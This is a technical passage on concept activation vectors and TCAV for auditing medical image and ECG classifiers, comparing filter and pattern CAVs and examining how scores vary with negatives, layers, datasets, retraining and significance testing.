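Suppose a layer outputs two numbers. A haemorrhage raises the first by 1 and doesn't affect the second, so the true direction is (1, 0). The brightness of the photograph varies at random and adds the same amount to both numbers. The first number alone is a poor detector, since a high value could mean a haemorrhage or just a bright photograph. Subtracting the second number from the first cancels the brightness and gives a perfect detector. The filter CAV is this detector's weights, (1, −1), scaled to length 1.

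If a network ignores haemorrhages and its logit equals the second number, its gradient is (0, 1) for every image. Its sensitivity along the filter CAV is then −1, and its TCAV score is 0. An auditor would report that haemorrhages count against the grade in every patient. The sensitivity along the true direction is 0, which is correct for a network that ignores haemorrhages.

*Navigating Neural Space* uses the term "distractor" for any signal in the activations that is unrelated to the concept, such as the brightness in this example. Distractors can be random noise or traces of other things in the image. A classifier gives them weight whenever that helps it separate the examples, which turns its weight vector away from the concept.

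### From classifier weights to a difference of means

Filter and pattern CAVs solve opposite prediction problems. Let $t$ be 1 for a positive example and 0 for a negative one, and let $a$ be the example's activation. A filter CAV comes from predicting the label from the activation, for instance by choosing the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that minimise

$$\sum (t - w \cdot a - b)^2$$

(usually with a penalty on large weights). A pattern CAV comes from predicting the activation from the label. Here the task is to find the vectors $h$ and $b$ that minimise

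$$\sum \lVert a - t\,h - b \rVert^2$$

This is a separate simple regression for each number in the activation, and the slope of a simple regression is a covariance divided by a variance:

$$h = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(a, t)}{\mathrm{var}(t)}$$

For yes-or-no labels, this reduces to a difference of means. Let $p$ be the share of positive examples, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ the mean activations of the positives and negatives, and $\bar a = p\mu_1 + (1-p)\mu_0$ the overall mean. The average label is $p$, so the covariance is the average of $(a - \bar a)(t - p)$. The positives contribute the left-hand term and the negatives the right-hand one:

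$$\mathrm{cov}(a,t) = p(1-p)(\mu_1 - \bar a) - (1-p)p(\mu_0 - \bar a) = p(1-p)(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

The variance of the labels is $p(1-p)$, which cancels and leaves

$$h = \mu_1 - \mu_0$$

A pattern CAV has no brightness component if the positives and negatives are equally bright on average, however much brightness varies within each set. In the two-number example, it is therefore (1, 0). Pattern CAVs also have no settings to tune, whereas a filter CAV depends on the type of classifier and the strength of the penalty.

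### The same network, two verdicts

A filter CAV can go wrong even when the distractors are uncorrelated. Suppose a finding raises both numbers by 1, so the mean difference is (1, 1). Among images with the same label, the numbers vary independently, with a variance of 4 for the first and 1 for the second. The network's gradient is (1, −1), so the finding's two effects on the logit cancel and its true influence is zero.

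The linear discriminant, a standard linear classifier, multiplies the mean difference by the inverse of the covariance matrix. Without correlation, this divides each difference by its variance and gives (1/4, 1/1), or (0.25, 1). The accuracies in the table assume sets of equal size and normally distributed activations.

| Vector | Direction | Images classified correctly | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
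| Pattern CAV | (1, 1) | 67% | 1 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 0 |
| Linear discriminant | (0.25, 1) | 71% | 1 × 0.25 − 1 × 1 = −0.75 |

The linear discriminant separates the images slightly better because it gives more weight to the less noisy number. But it is 31 degrees off the true direction, enough to make a finding with no influence appear to have a negative one. If the gradient were the same for all images, the TCAV score would be 0 in nearly every run, and the result would pass a significance test. Pattern CAVs from different probe sets would give sensitivities slightly above or below zero by chance, so their scores would average about 0.5 and the finding would correctly fail the test.

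*Navigating Neural Space* reports a simulation that rotated the distractor while keeping the gradient and concept direction fixed. The sensitivity along the filter CAV changed with the distractor's angle, while the sensitivity along the pattern CAV remained at zero.

The result for a filter CAV can depend on the units in which a layer stores its numbers. Suppose a developer multiplies the second number by 10 and divides the weight that follows it by 10. The network's diagnoses do not change. The mean difference is now (1, 10), the variances are 4 and 100, and the gradient is (1, −0.1). The linear discriminant becomes (0.25, 0.1), and its sensitivity is 0.25 − 0.01 = 0.24, so the spurious influence has changed from negative to positive. The pattern CAV's sensitivity is still 1 − 1 = 0.

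Dividing each number by its standard deviation before fitting the classifier would correct the error in this example, because the two methods agree when the numbers are uncorrelated and have equal variances. In the brightness example the numbers share noise, so this scaling would not be enough.

### Tests in which the direction is known

*Navigating Neural Space* tests whether this matters in real networks by using concepts that can be added to an image and removed again. It adds a timestamp to 1% of the melanoma images in ISIC 2019, a public collection of skin photographs. For a network that sorts children's hand X-rays into five age groups, it brightens 20% of the X-rays in one group. Each altered image has an unaltered copy, and the difference between their activations is the concept's true direction for that image.

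Pattern CAVs were closer to the true direction at all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, an older image network, for both types of image. Filter CAVs were better at separating images with the feature from images without it, so they scored higher on the accuracy that researchers normally report, even though their direction was worse. Rescaling the activations improved the filter CAVs, but pattern CAVs were still closer.

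The comparison somewhat favours pattern CAVs, since the true direction is also a difference between activations. That direction is still a sensible target, because it shows how the network's activations change when only the feature is added to the image. The bigger uncertainty is whether the result carries over to clinical findings, because a haemorrhage, unlike a timestamp, often appears alongside other lesions.

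The study used FunnyBirds, the artificial bird images, to test the TCAV scores themselves. Each of the ten classes was defined by one part, such as a particular yellow beak or red wing, while all other parts varied at random. An accurate network therefore has to use the defining part, and the score for that part should be far from 0.5. The researchers measured this distance, which can be at most 0.5. Pattern CAVs reached 0.5 for all three networks tested. Filter CAVs reached it for ResNet18 but fell short for VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0.

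They attribute the ResNet18 result to sensitivity that spreads over the whole image and makes noise less important. The architecture may be a simpler explanation. In a standard ResNet18, only averaging and a weighted sum follow the last block, so if the activations came from there, every score had to be 0 or 1, and even a random vector would have reached the maximum. The measure also ignores the sign, so a vector pointing backwards would score as well as a correct one. The wing example is more convincing evidence, because filter CAVs wrongly counted the wing against its own class.

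### When a filter CAV is the better choice

*Navigating Neural Space* recommends filter CAVs for deciding whether a concept is present in an image, because separating images is what a classifier is for. An auditor who wants to know whether a network encodes microaneurysms should therefore use a classifier, and one who wants to know whether the grade is sensitive to them should use a pattern CAV. (Developers also use pattern CAVs to correct networks that rely on shortcuts.)

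Pattern CAVs also have a weakness when findings occur together. In the earlier example with haemorrhages and healthy retinas, 90% of the positives also showed microaneurysms, so the difference of means was (0, 0.9, 1), almost as much "microaneurysm" as "haemorrhage". A linear classifier could predict the label perfectly from the haemorrhage number alone, and its weights would then point in the right direction, (0, 0, 1). Real layers are much noisier, and a classifier fitted to a hundred images is unlikely to find exactly this direction. But a difference of means includes everything that differs on average between the two sets, so choosing matching negatives is more important with pattern CAVs.

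The pasted images that Corbetta and colleagues make from healthy retinas suit pattern CAVs well, because the lesion is meant to be the main systematic difference between the positives and the negatives. An auditor could also use them to repeat the alignment test for haemorrhages, by making a positive and a negative version of the same healthy eye and comparing the difference in their activations with the CAV made from real photographs. A small angle between the two would be good evidence that the vector represents haemorrhages.

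### Red triangles

Nicolson and colleagues studied entanglement with Elements, a set of computer-generated images. Each image contains four objects that vary in colour, shape and texture, and the network has to recognise combinations such as "striped triangles". They trained networks on three versions of the dataset:

| Version | Rule for red and triangles | Similarity of the two CAVs |
|---|---|---|
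| 1 | All combinations are equally common | No positive similarity |
| 2 | Only triangles can be red, but triangles can have other colours | Slightly positive |
| 3 | Every triangle is red and every red object is a triangle | Almost as similar as a concept is to itself |

They measured similarity by training many CAVs per concept and averaging the cosines between them. A matrix with a row and column for each concept makes unexpected pairs easy to spot. Concepts that exclude each other, such as red and blue, often had negative cosines. The "red" vector therefore also means "not blue" and "not green", and a positive sensitivity to it could come from any of these.

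The class "striped triangles" shows how entanglement affects the scores. Only stripes and triangles define the class, and in version 1 only these two concepts scored high across several layers. In version 2, red also scored high. The network recognised all 2,374 test images with striped triangles. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that the network probably didn't use colour and that the high score for red was misleading.

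Perfect accuracy is weak evidence that the network ignores red, because every red striped object in version 2 is a striped triangle, and the network could treat red as additional evidence without making a mistake. Showing it a red striped square, which it never saw in training, would test this. If the logit for "striped triangles" rose, the score for red was right. The TCAV score alone can't show whether the network used red or the vector was just mixed.

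The same experiment also changed both the network's training data and the examples used to compute the vectors. The positive examples for a concept contain only combinations that occur in that version of the dataset, so every "red" example in version 2 shows triangles. The vectors could resemble each other because of what the network learned, because of the examples, or both. Retinopathy data also combine these two causes, because the training and probe photographs both come from patients whose lesions occur together.

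An auditor can test for entanglement more directly by checking whether a vector detects a finding other than the one it is named after. By Nicolson and colleagues' definition, the "haemorrhage" vector is entangled with microaneurysms if images with microaneurysms get higher values along it than images without them. The auditor would need photographs that show microaneurysms but no haemorrhages. These are easy to find, since they are the photographs of eyes with grade 1 retinopathy.

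### Vectors that depend on position

A layer's activation usually keeps a record of where things are in the image. If all the examples of a finding show it on the left, the vector can come to mean "this finding on the left". To make this visible, Nicolson and colleagues fold the CAV back into the layer's grid and compute its length at each position:

$$S_{i,j} = \sqrt{\sum_{d} v_{i,j,d}^2}$$

For the layer with 2,048 grids of 8 by 8 cells, $i$ and $j$ specify one of 64 positions, and the sum runs over 2,048 numbers. The 64 lengths, called spatial norms, form an 8 by 8 map. Where the map is close to zero, the gradient has almost no effect on the sensitivity, so that part of the image has little effect on the TCAV score.

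The average map was even when the examples showed stripes anywhere in the image, but when the stripes were only on one side, it was strong on that side and close to zero on the other. Individual vectors can still be uneven when the average is even, because their differences cancel out over many runs.

In retinal photographs, the optic disc lies on opposite sides in left and right eyes. If most haemorrhage examples were left eyes and most negatives were right eyes, the vector could partly represent the disc's position. Mirroring half the images in each set would prevent this.

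A vector's dependence on position can also be useful. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network with classes such as "striped triangles on the left" and made separate vectors for stripes on the left and on the right. The left-hand vector scored high for this class, while the right-hand one often didn't differ significantly from random vectors. An auditor could use such a pair to check whether a retinopathy network responds the same way to haemorrhages near the edge of the photograph and in the centre. The maps don't work for vision transformers, although Nicolson and colleagues found preliminary evidence that vectors from these networks can depend on position too.

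### The melanoma re-analysis

Nicolson and colleagues then applied these checks to skin cancer diagnosis. Yan and colleagues had used CAVs for this in a 2023 study, but their dataset isn't public, so Nicolson and colleagues used a similar set-up with public data. The results therefore apply more to the general approach than to the 2023 study, which also didn't compute TCAV scores.

The network was a ResNet50 pretrained on images of everyday objects and fine-tuned on ISIC 2019 to detect melanoma. Its AUC on validation images was 0.91. The 12 clinical concepts, including regular and irregular streaks, came from derm7pt, where experts had labelled them. The researchers also hand-labelled three possible confounders: rulers, dark corners (from a round aperture) and dark borders (blacked-out rectangles). For each concept, they used 70 images and trained 30 CAVs.

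Their first attempt, with random images as negatives, went badly. They switched to images in which experts had marked the feature as absent, which helped somewhat:

| Concepts | Negative examples | Accuracy of the classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical | Random images | 50–65% |
| Clinical | Images labelled "absent" | 60–75% |
| Confounders | Random images | 80–90% |

Guessing gives 50% accuracy when the two sets are the same size, so some of the clinical vectors represented almost nothing. A ruler is much easier to detect than an irregular streak, so this kind of test is more likely to work for artifacts than for the findings doctors care about.

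The TCAV scores still looked good. Irregular and atypical features scored high for melanoma, as they should. Many of the clinical scores agreed across layers, and the confounders often had no significant effect. Without further checks, an auditor could have reported that the network relies on much the same features as a dermatologist, and not on artifacts.

The scores for the clinical concepts were also similar with both sets of negatives, even though the classifiers differed in accuracy. This is hardly reassuring, because if vectors that barely detect a finding still give the scores that textbooks would predict, they may be detecting something that accompanies the finding, such as a general difference between melanomas and harmless moles. The same doubt applies to the derm7pt results of Lucieri and colleagues.

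In the similarity matrix, when "absent" images were the negatives, the vectors for regular and irregular versions of a feature were often more similar to each other than to any other concept. This is a further concern, because one would expect them to point in different directions. For example, the vector for regular vascular structures (visible blood vessels) had a cosine of 0.11 with irregular vascular structures and a zero or negative cosine with every other concept. The pattern disappeared with random negatives.

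Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the shared negatives are responsible. For pattern CAVs, one can see why. Writing $\mu$ for the mean activations, the two vectors are

$$v_{\text{regular}} = \mu_{\text{regular}} - \mu_{\text{absent}}, \qquad v_{\text{irregular}} = \mu_{\text{irregular}} - \mu_{\text{absent}}$$

The vectors for regular and irregular vessels both include the step from "no vessels" to "vessels". If the three means are equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle, so the angle between the vectors is 60 degrees and its cosine is 0.5. I would therefore expect a positive cosine even if the network distinguishes regular from irregular vessels perfectly. With random negatives, all the concepts share the same kind of comparison, so the opposites no longer stand out.

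The researchers conclude that the vectors don't represent the concepts they are named after. The cosine of 0.11 alone may not justify this conclusion, since vessels are present in both cases. But it does show that the name "irregular vascular structures" is misleading, because a high score could mean that the network responds to vessels of any kind. To test for irregularity, an auditor should use images with regular vessels as the negatives. The "absent" mean then cancels, and the vector becomes $\mu_{\text{irregular}} - \mu_{\text{regular}}$, a relative CAV.

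The maps of the spatial norms were more encouraging. The vectors for clinical concepts were strongest in the centre, where the lesion is, and in earlier layers the vector for dark corners was strongest in the corners. But the vector for dark borders was strong only at the top. Nicolson and colleagues suspected an imbalance in the examples and retrained the confounder vectors on randomly flipped images. Accuracy improved and more scores became significant, but the map hardly changed.

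The researchers judged that neither set of clinical vectors could produce meaningful TCAV scores. The confounder vectors were usable but gave little certainty. The network seemed to respond to dark corners, though the evidence was weak. The results for rulers were inconclusive because they differed between layers.

### Regions instead of directions

Using any of these vectors means assuming that a finding corresponds to one direction. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, argue that there is no reason to expect this, because nobody trained the network to separate the concept. They give the example of a network that distinguishes tigers, lions, cows and zebras. Suppose that in a layer that outputs two numbers, tigers lie around (1, 1), zebras around (−1, −1), lions around (1, −1) and cows around (−1, 1). A straight line can separate any one animal from the other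 three, so the network can classify them all, but no straight line separates the striped animals from the plain ones. The difference between the two groups' means gives no direction either, since both means are (0, 0).

Something similar could happen with haemorrhages if a network grouped eyes with moderate and proliferative retinopathy into separate clusters. The network would still encode haemorrhages, but no single vector could represent them.

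Their alternative requires only that activations close to each other mostly agree on whether the concept is present. For any activation $a$, they compute a concept density:

$$\rho(a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \kappa(a, a_n^{+}) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \kappa(a, a_n^{-})$$

Here $a_n^{+}$ and $a_n^{-}$ are the activations of $N$ positive and $N$ negative examples, and $\kappa$ is a kernel, a function that is large for nearby points and small for distant ones. The density is positive where positive examples dominate. In practice, they fit a support vector machine with such a kernel, which can draw curved boundaries and uses only some of the examples. The concept activation region is the part of the space that the support vector machine classifies as positive, and the TCAR score is the share of a class's images whose activations lie in this region.

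They compared regions and vectors on networks for handwritten digits, heartbeat recordings and 200 species of birds, with 200 positive and 200 negative examples per concept. The regions detected the concepts more accurately on new examples, especially in deeper layers. These layers have fewer numbers, which makes it harder to separate examples with a flat boundary. The researchers then correlated the scores with the share of each class that really shows the concept, according to human labels:

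| Data | Correlation for TCAR | Correlation for TCAV |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Heartbeats | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Birds | 0.86 | 0.52 |

They take this to mean that TCAR describes the network more faithfully. But the benchmark scores methods on how well they measure how common a concept is, while TCAV measures whether the output responds to it. If every eye in grade 3 had microaneurysms and the network ignored them, a TCAR score of 1 would match the labels perfectly, while a TCAV score near 0.5 would correctly show that the output doesn't respond to them. The comparison also used the layer just before the output, where TCAV works badly. The heartbeat network has only two classes, so if only a linear layer and the softmax follow that layer, each TCAV score there must be 0 or 1.

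TCAR's biggest drawback for an audit is that it can't show whether a finding raises or lowers a logit, because it doesn't use the gradient of the output. It can show what the network encodes, but not whether the finding affects the grade. An auditor could instead use the direction in which the density rises fastest, but this direction changes from image to image, so the finding would no longer have a single vector.

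A curved boundary also requires the auditor to choose the kernel's width, and a flexible classifier may work out the concept from scattered clues that the network itself never combines. Computing the full density takes longer with every additional example. Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that, for kernels that depend only on distance, rotating the activation space doesn't change the regions. But multiplying one number by 10, as in the earlier example, changes the distances and can change the regions.

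A saliency map for the concept itself, of the pixels that most affect the density, would be a useful addition. For a retinal network, it could show whether the "haemorrhage" region responds to the lesions or to the edge of the photograph, although it would have the usual problems of saliency maps.

The medical example in the paper doesn't need curved boundaries. Crabbé and van der Schaar trained a network on records of 171,942 men with prostate cancer to predict which of them would die of it. The inputs included the two Gleason scores, which describe how abnormal the tumour looks under the microscope. The concepts were the five grades that doctors calculate from these scores. Classifiers with a flat boundary recognised the grades with 90–100% accuracy, and higher grades were associated with predicted death. The researchers conclude that the network had discovered the grading system. But because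 the grades follow directly from two of the inputs, a network could preserve enough information to recover them without using them as grades. Running the same test on an untrained network would show how much of the accuracy comes from training.

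## Would a repeated test give the same answer?

Two auditors who test the same finding against the same grade can get different scores. They may have drawn different random negatives, chosen different layers or taken their photographs from different hospitals. If the developer retrained the network between the audits, they also tested different networks. Researchers usually repeat the test only with new negatives, because that requires only computing time. A score that stays the same across these repeats can still change with the layer, the hospital or the network.

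### New random negatives

Wenkmann and Garreau point out that the same concept can score 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in another when only the random examples change. They keep the positive examples fixed and increase the number of random examples, $N$. They measure the CAV's variability by summing the variances of its components over repeated draws, and prove that this sum shrinks in proportion to $1/N$ for large $N$. Using ten times as many random examples therefore reduces the variance to a tenth and the typical deviation to about a third.

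In practice, the positive examples vary too. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, derive the full variance of a pattern CAV made from $n$ positives and $N$ negatives. Added up over all the numbers in the vector, it is

$$\frac{\sigma_+^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_-^2}{N}$$

where $\sigma_+^2$ and $\sigma_-^2$ are the total variances of the activations within the two sets. Suppose both are 100. With 50 positives and 50 negatives, the variance of the vector is 4, and with 5,000 negatives it is still 2.02. More negatives can't make up for a small set of positives, so an auditor who collects new photographs of haemorrhages will get a somewhat different vector. The same paper also shows that anyone who controls the non-concept images can manipulate the scores, so it matters who chooses them.

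Wenkmann and Garreau tested their result on a ResNet-50 with textures such as stripes. They increased $N$ from 10 to 300 and fitted a curve of the form $a/N + b$ to the variance. The table shows what these curves imply at one layer. If the variance were exactly proportional to $1/N$, about 3% of the variance at $N = 10$ would remain at $N = 300$.

| Type of CAV | Fitted curve | Variance at N = 10 | Variance at N = 300 | Share remaining |
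|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern | 7.24/N + 0.011 | 0.73 | 0.035 | 5% |
| Filter, logistic regression | 7.71/N + 0.100 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 14% |
| Filter, support vector machine | 3.01/N + 0.488 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 63% |

The constant $b$ probably comes mostly from randomness in how the software fits the classifier, and adding examples doesn't remove that randomness. The constant is largest for the support vector machine, the default in the original software.

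A more stable vector doesn't always give a more stable score, because the score depends only on the signs of the sensitivities. Suppose 70% of a class's images have clearly positive sensitivities, 10% have clearly negative ones, and 20% have sensitivities so close to zero that a tiny turn of the vector changes their sign. If these borderline images change sign together, the score jumps between 0.7 and 0.9. The 2026 paper on α-TCAV by Schnoor and colleagues treats the sign of a fixed image's sensitivity as random, with probability $p$ of being positive. The image adds 1 to the count if the sign is positive and 0 otherwise, so its contribution has variance $p(1-p)$. This is largest when $p$ is one half, so borderline images contribute the most noise.

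In the fitted curve for logistic regression at the layer in the table, the standard deviation of the TCAV score falls from about 0.07 with 10 random examples to about 0.04 with 300, where it levels off. In one layer of a text model, it levels off at about 0.15.

For a stable vector, Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend using a pattern CAV and as many random examples as possible. For a stable score, they recommend dividing the random examples among several runs and averaging the results, since the variance of an average over $s$ independent runs falls as $1/s$.

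However, using fewer random examples in each run can change the average score. Suppose every image in a class has a sensitivity two standard deviations above zero, where the standard deviation measures the noise from the random examples. If the noise is normally distributed, about 98% of the votes are positive. With a quarter as many random examples, the noise doubles, so the sensitivity is one standard deviation above zero and about 84% of the votes are positive. The average score is then 0.84 instead of 0.98, no matter how many runs the auditor adds. A report should therefore give the number of examples per run as well as the number of runs.

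Some researchers average the vectors instead. *Translating theory into practice*, a study of privacy risks in concept-based explanations that used skin and retinal images, averaged 100 CAVs from different random draws into one. For pattern CAVs with the same positives and equally large sets of negatives, this is the same as pooling all the negatives. Averaging makes the direction more stable, but the resulting single score no longer shows how much the scores varied between runs.

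### Another layer

Nicolson and colleagues call vectors in two layers consistent if a step along either one has the same effect on the network. Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be an image's activations in the earlier and the later layer, $v_1$ and $v_2$ the two concept vectors, and $f$ the part of the network that turns $a_1$ into $a_2$. The vectors are consistent if, for every image,

$$f(a_1 + v_1) = a_2 + v_2$$

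A single ReLU can make consistent vectors impossible. Suppose $v_1$ adds 1 to a number that then passes through a ReLU. For an image where the number is 2, the output rises from 2 to 3, but for an image where it is −2, the output stays at 0. No single $v_2$ matches both changes. Nicolson and colleagues prove that consistent vectors exist only if $f$ is linear apart from a term that repeats exactly after each step along $v_1$, a condition that is very unlikely to hold in a real network.

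The definition is so strict that almost no network meets it, so the size of the disagreement matters more. For "striped" in a ResNet-50, the vectors from two layers had more similar effects than vectors made from random images. But even when the researchers adjusted the later layer's vector to match the earlier one as closely as possible, a difference remained.

The scores can contradict each other between layers. In a network trained on Elements, the computer-generated images, the researchers tested the concept "cross" for the class "solid red squares". The score at one layer suggested that crosses raise the logit, while the score at the next suggested that they lower it. The classifiers recognised shapes with over 93% accuracy at every layer tested, so poor detection doesn't explain the contradiction. The positive result is probably the misleading one, because a cross isn't a square, but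 an auditor of a diagnostic network seldom has such a clear expectation.

To find out how common this is, Nicolson and colleagues count how many of the layers with significant results score above the null, which is the mean score of random CAVs. If $m$ out of $L$ layers do, the layer consistency score is

$$\left|2\left(\frac{m}{L} - 0.5\right)\right|$$

It is 1 if all the layers are on the same side and 0 if they are evenly split.

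| | Elements | ResNet-50 on everyday photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations of concept and class | 690 | 96 |
| Mean layer consistency | 0.841 | 0.868 |
| Share at or below 0.5 | 23% | 14% |
| Share at exactly 0 | 5.5% | 2.1% |

The researchers used eight layers of the ResNet-50, so a score of 0.5 means that two layers disagree with the other six. If each layer landed above or below the null at random, the mean score would be about 0.27, not 0, so the reported means are weaker evidence of agreement than they look. Neighbouring layers also share most of their computation, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. If two findings tend to appear together in the examples, the vectors can be wrong in the same way at every layer.

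Scores may also differ between layers because the layers' vectors represent different versions of a concept. When Nicolson and colleagues generated images that matched the "car" vectors, the images for early layers showed box-like shapes and those for later layers showed recognisable parts of cars. A "haemorrhage" vector could similarly represent any dark red patch in an early layer and something closer to the lesion in a later one. Both scores could then be correct because they would measure different properties.

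In the melanoma re-analysis, "ruler" scored above the null at layer 3.4 and below it at layer 4.2, although the classifiers' accuracies differed by less than 1%. Layer 4.2 may be the last convolutional layer, which Nicolson and colleagues left out of their other ResNet-50 experiments. If so, each ruler vector could score only 0 or 1 there, which may partly explain the disagreement. An auditor should choose suitable layers before computing any scores and then report the results for all of them, because it is otherwise easy to pick the layer that gives the most convenient answer.

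### Images from another hospital

When Ramaswamy and colleagues changed the source of their everyday pictures, the vectors for the same concept became almost perpendicular. *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors*, the 2025 chest X-ray study, made a similar comparison with two large medical collections, NIH and CheXpert. It used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a list of numbers and reconstructs the image from them. This network had not learned to make diagnoses, so the results concern the stability of the vectors, not TCAV scores.

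The researchers drew batches of 500 X-rays, half with a given condition and half without, and fitted a linear classifier to the compressed images. The concepts were the collections' diagnostic labels, which software had extracted from radiologists' reports. For atelectasis, the table gives the average cosine similarities for single-batch vectors and for averages of several vectors.

| Comparison | Single vectors | Averaged vectors |
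|---|---|---|
| Within NIH | 0.27 | 0.97 |
| Within CheXpert | 0.22 | 0.97 |
| Between NIH and CheXpert | 0.10 | 0.41 |

Single vectors were unstable even within one collection, and the first two figures may still be too high. The similarities have a standard deviation of 0.24 within NIH and 0.08 between the collections. The larger spread would be expected if a tenth of the NIH comparisons paired a vector with itself. In that case, the similarity between *different* NIH vectors was only about 0.18.

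Averaging removed most of the sampling noise, but the vectors from the two collections remained about 66 degrees apart. More averaging would hardly reduce this angle, since the averaged vectors within each collection already agree almost perfectly. The remaining difference must come from something other than sampling noise, such as the patients, the equipment or the labelling software.

The researchers consider a similarity of 0.41 a sign that the vectors generalise, because random vectors have a similarity near 0. The two vectors are related, but they can still give opposite answers. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0.41, 0.91) have a similarity of 0.41. If a logit has the gradient (1, −0.6), its sensitivity is 1 along the first vector and about −0.14 along the second. An auditor with X-rays from both hospitals should therefore compute the scores separately for each hospital before pooling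 the images.

The study also used the vectors to make counterfactual images, which show how an X-ray would look with more or less of a condition. The researchers added the vector to the compressed X-ray or subtracted it, then had the autoencoder reconstruct the image. For cardiomegaly, this visibly enlarged or shrank the heart. They then measured how well the changed area overlapped with the region marked for the condition, on a scale from 0 to 1. The averaged NIH vector scored 0.36 for cardiomegaly and the averaged CheXpert vector 0.22, so the counterfactual images also depended on which dataset the vector came from. For atelectasis, the scores were 0.04 and 0.03, so neither vector changed the right part of the image. The researchers suspect that the autoencoder reconstructs small details too poorly and that small abnormalities vary too much in location.

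### A retrained network

Training starts from random numbers and uses the examples in random order, so two networks with the same design and data can end up with different internal representations. *Can We Trust Concept-Based ECG Explanations?* (Jennah, Indjaren and colleagues, 2026) tests whether concept results still hold after a network is retrained. It covers electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), not images, and only one network architecture.

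The network detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in 10-second segments of heart recordings. The data contain 84 recordings, each about a day long, and the original network had an AUC of 0.976 on patients who were not in its training data. At three depths in the network, the researchers tested three concepts: irregular timing of the heartbeats, abnormal beats, and distance in time from a change of rhythm. They then trained the network four more times with different random seeds and repeated the analysis on each version, with 200 CAVs for every combination of concept and depth.

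A result counted as replicated if it was significant and had the same direction in all five networks. It counted as a reversal if it was significant in the original network and significant in the opposite direction in at least one copy.

| Concept | Depth | Networks with a positive effect | With a negative effect | Not significant | Published verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular timing | Early | 5 | 0 | 0 | Replicates |
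| Irregular timing | Middle | 2 | 2 | 1 | Reversal |
| Irregular timing | Final | 3 | 0 | 2 | Inconclusive |
| Abnormal beats | Early | 5 | 0 | 0 | Replicates |
| Abnormal beats | Middle | 3 | 2 | 0 | Reversal |
| Abnormal beats | Final | 4 | 0 | 1 | Inconclusive |
| Distance from rhythm change | Early | 2 | 3 | 0 | Reversal |
| Distance from rhythm change | Middle | 0 | 4 | 1 | Replicates |
| Distance from rhythm change | Final | 2 | 2 | 1 | Reversal |

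According to the paper, three of the nine combinations replicated. Only two meet its definition of replication, because the negative effect of distance at the middle depth was not significant in the original network.

A strong result in one network did not always recur in retrained copies. At the final depth, distance from a rhythm change had a highly significant negative effect in the original network. The effect remained negative and highly significant when the researchers made the vectors only from segments without atrial fibrillation, so that the vectors would not simply represent the diagnosis. But in two of the retrained copies, the effect was significant and positive.

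The experiment can't show whether the networks used the concepts differently or whether some of the vectors were poor. The table gives only directions, so a reversal could be as small as a change from 0.52 to 0.48. The paper reports accuracy only for the original network, so a copy that trained badly could account for some of the disagreement. Jennah and colleagues say that five networks are enough to show that reversals happen but not to estimate how often.

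No equivalent study appears to have retrained a medical image classifier and repeated TCAV on every copy. *Cracks in Embeddings* (2026) fine-tuned four chest X-ray models with three additional seeds each, but measured only how well they classified the images. The standard deviation of their average AUC ranged from 0.001 or less to 0.014. Even with AUC this stable, TCAV results could differ between copies, because two networks can reach the same diagnoses through different features.

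The nearest evidence on concepts in images comes from bird photographs, which *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) used to compare the concepts that an algorithm found in different networks. Changing the fine-tuning seed changed the concepts, but their average similarity was about 0.89, compared with about 0.80 for networks with different pretraining. The networks with different seeds started from the same pretrained weights, which probably kept their concepts similar. Diagnostic image networks often start from pretrained weights too, so their concept scores may be more stable than those of the electrocardiogram network, but nobody seems to have checked.

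How much it matters that a retrained network can give a different result depends on the claim. If an auditor reports on one finished network, a different result in a retrained copy doesn't make the report wrong. But the auditor can't assume the report applies to the next version of the product, even if the developer changed only the random seed. A researcher who claims that retinopathy networks in general respond to microaneurysms has to test several of them.

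### What the significance test repeats

In the original t-test, even a negligible effect, such as a mean score of 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.10, is significant with the 500 runs that Kim and colleagues typically use:

$$t = \frac{0.52 - 0.50}{0.10/\sqrt{500}} \approx 4.5$$

With 20 runs, $t$ is only about 0.9. The table shows the test's outcome for the same result at the numbers of runs used in different studies, though not all of those studies used this exact test.

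| Runs | Example | t for a mean of 0.52 | p-value | Lowest mean above 0.5 that is significant at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection* | 0.9 | 0.38 | 0.547 |
| 30 | Nicolson and colleagues | 1.1 | 0.28 | 0.537 |
| 200 | Jennah and colleagues | 2.8 | 0.005 | 0.514 |
| 500 | Kim and colleagues | 4.5 | 0.00001 | 0.509 |

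The auditor can add runs at will, so almost any concept will eventually become significant. The mean score and the spread between runs are therefore more informative than the p-value.

The runs also usually share the same positive examples, class images and network, and differ only in their negatives. A tiny p-value therefore means only that another batch of negatives would probably give a similar mean. Suppose a score of 0.7 comes from 50 photographs of different patients, the number per grade that Storås and Sundgaard used. Even if the vector were known exactly, the choice of patients would give the score a standard error of $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3 / 50}$, or about 0.065, and more runs would not reduce it. An auditor can include this uncertainty by recomputing the score on random resamples of the patients.

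Comparing the score with 0.5 can also be wrong, because exact zeros count as "no". If 20% of the images have a gradient of zero at the chosen layer, random directions score 0.4 on average, and a meaningless concept would seem to be evidence against the class. Comparing with the scores of random CAVs avoids this error, because those scores come from the same layer and the same scoring rule.

However, comparing the mean scores of concept CAVs and random CAVs, as Welch's t-test does, isn't enough. Suppose 30 concept CAVs have a mean score of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.05, while 30 random CAVs have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.15. Welch's test gives a $t$ of about 6.9, which is highly significant. But if the random scores are roughly normally distributed, about 18% of them are at least as far from 0.5 as the concept's mean. The concept's scores cluster tightly because its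 CAVs share the same positive examples, and any fixed set of pictures could produce a similar cluster.

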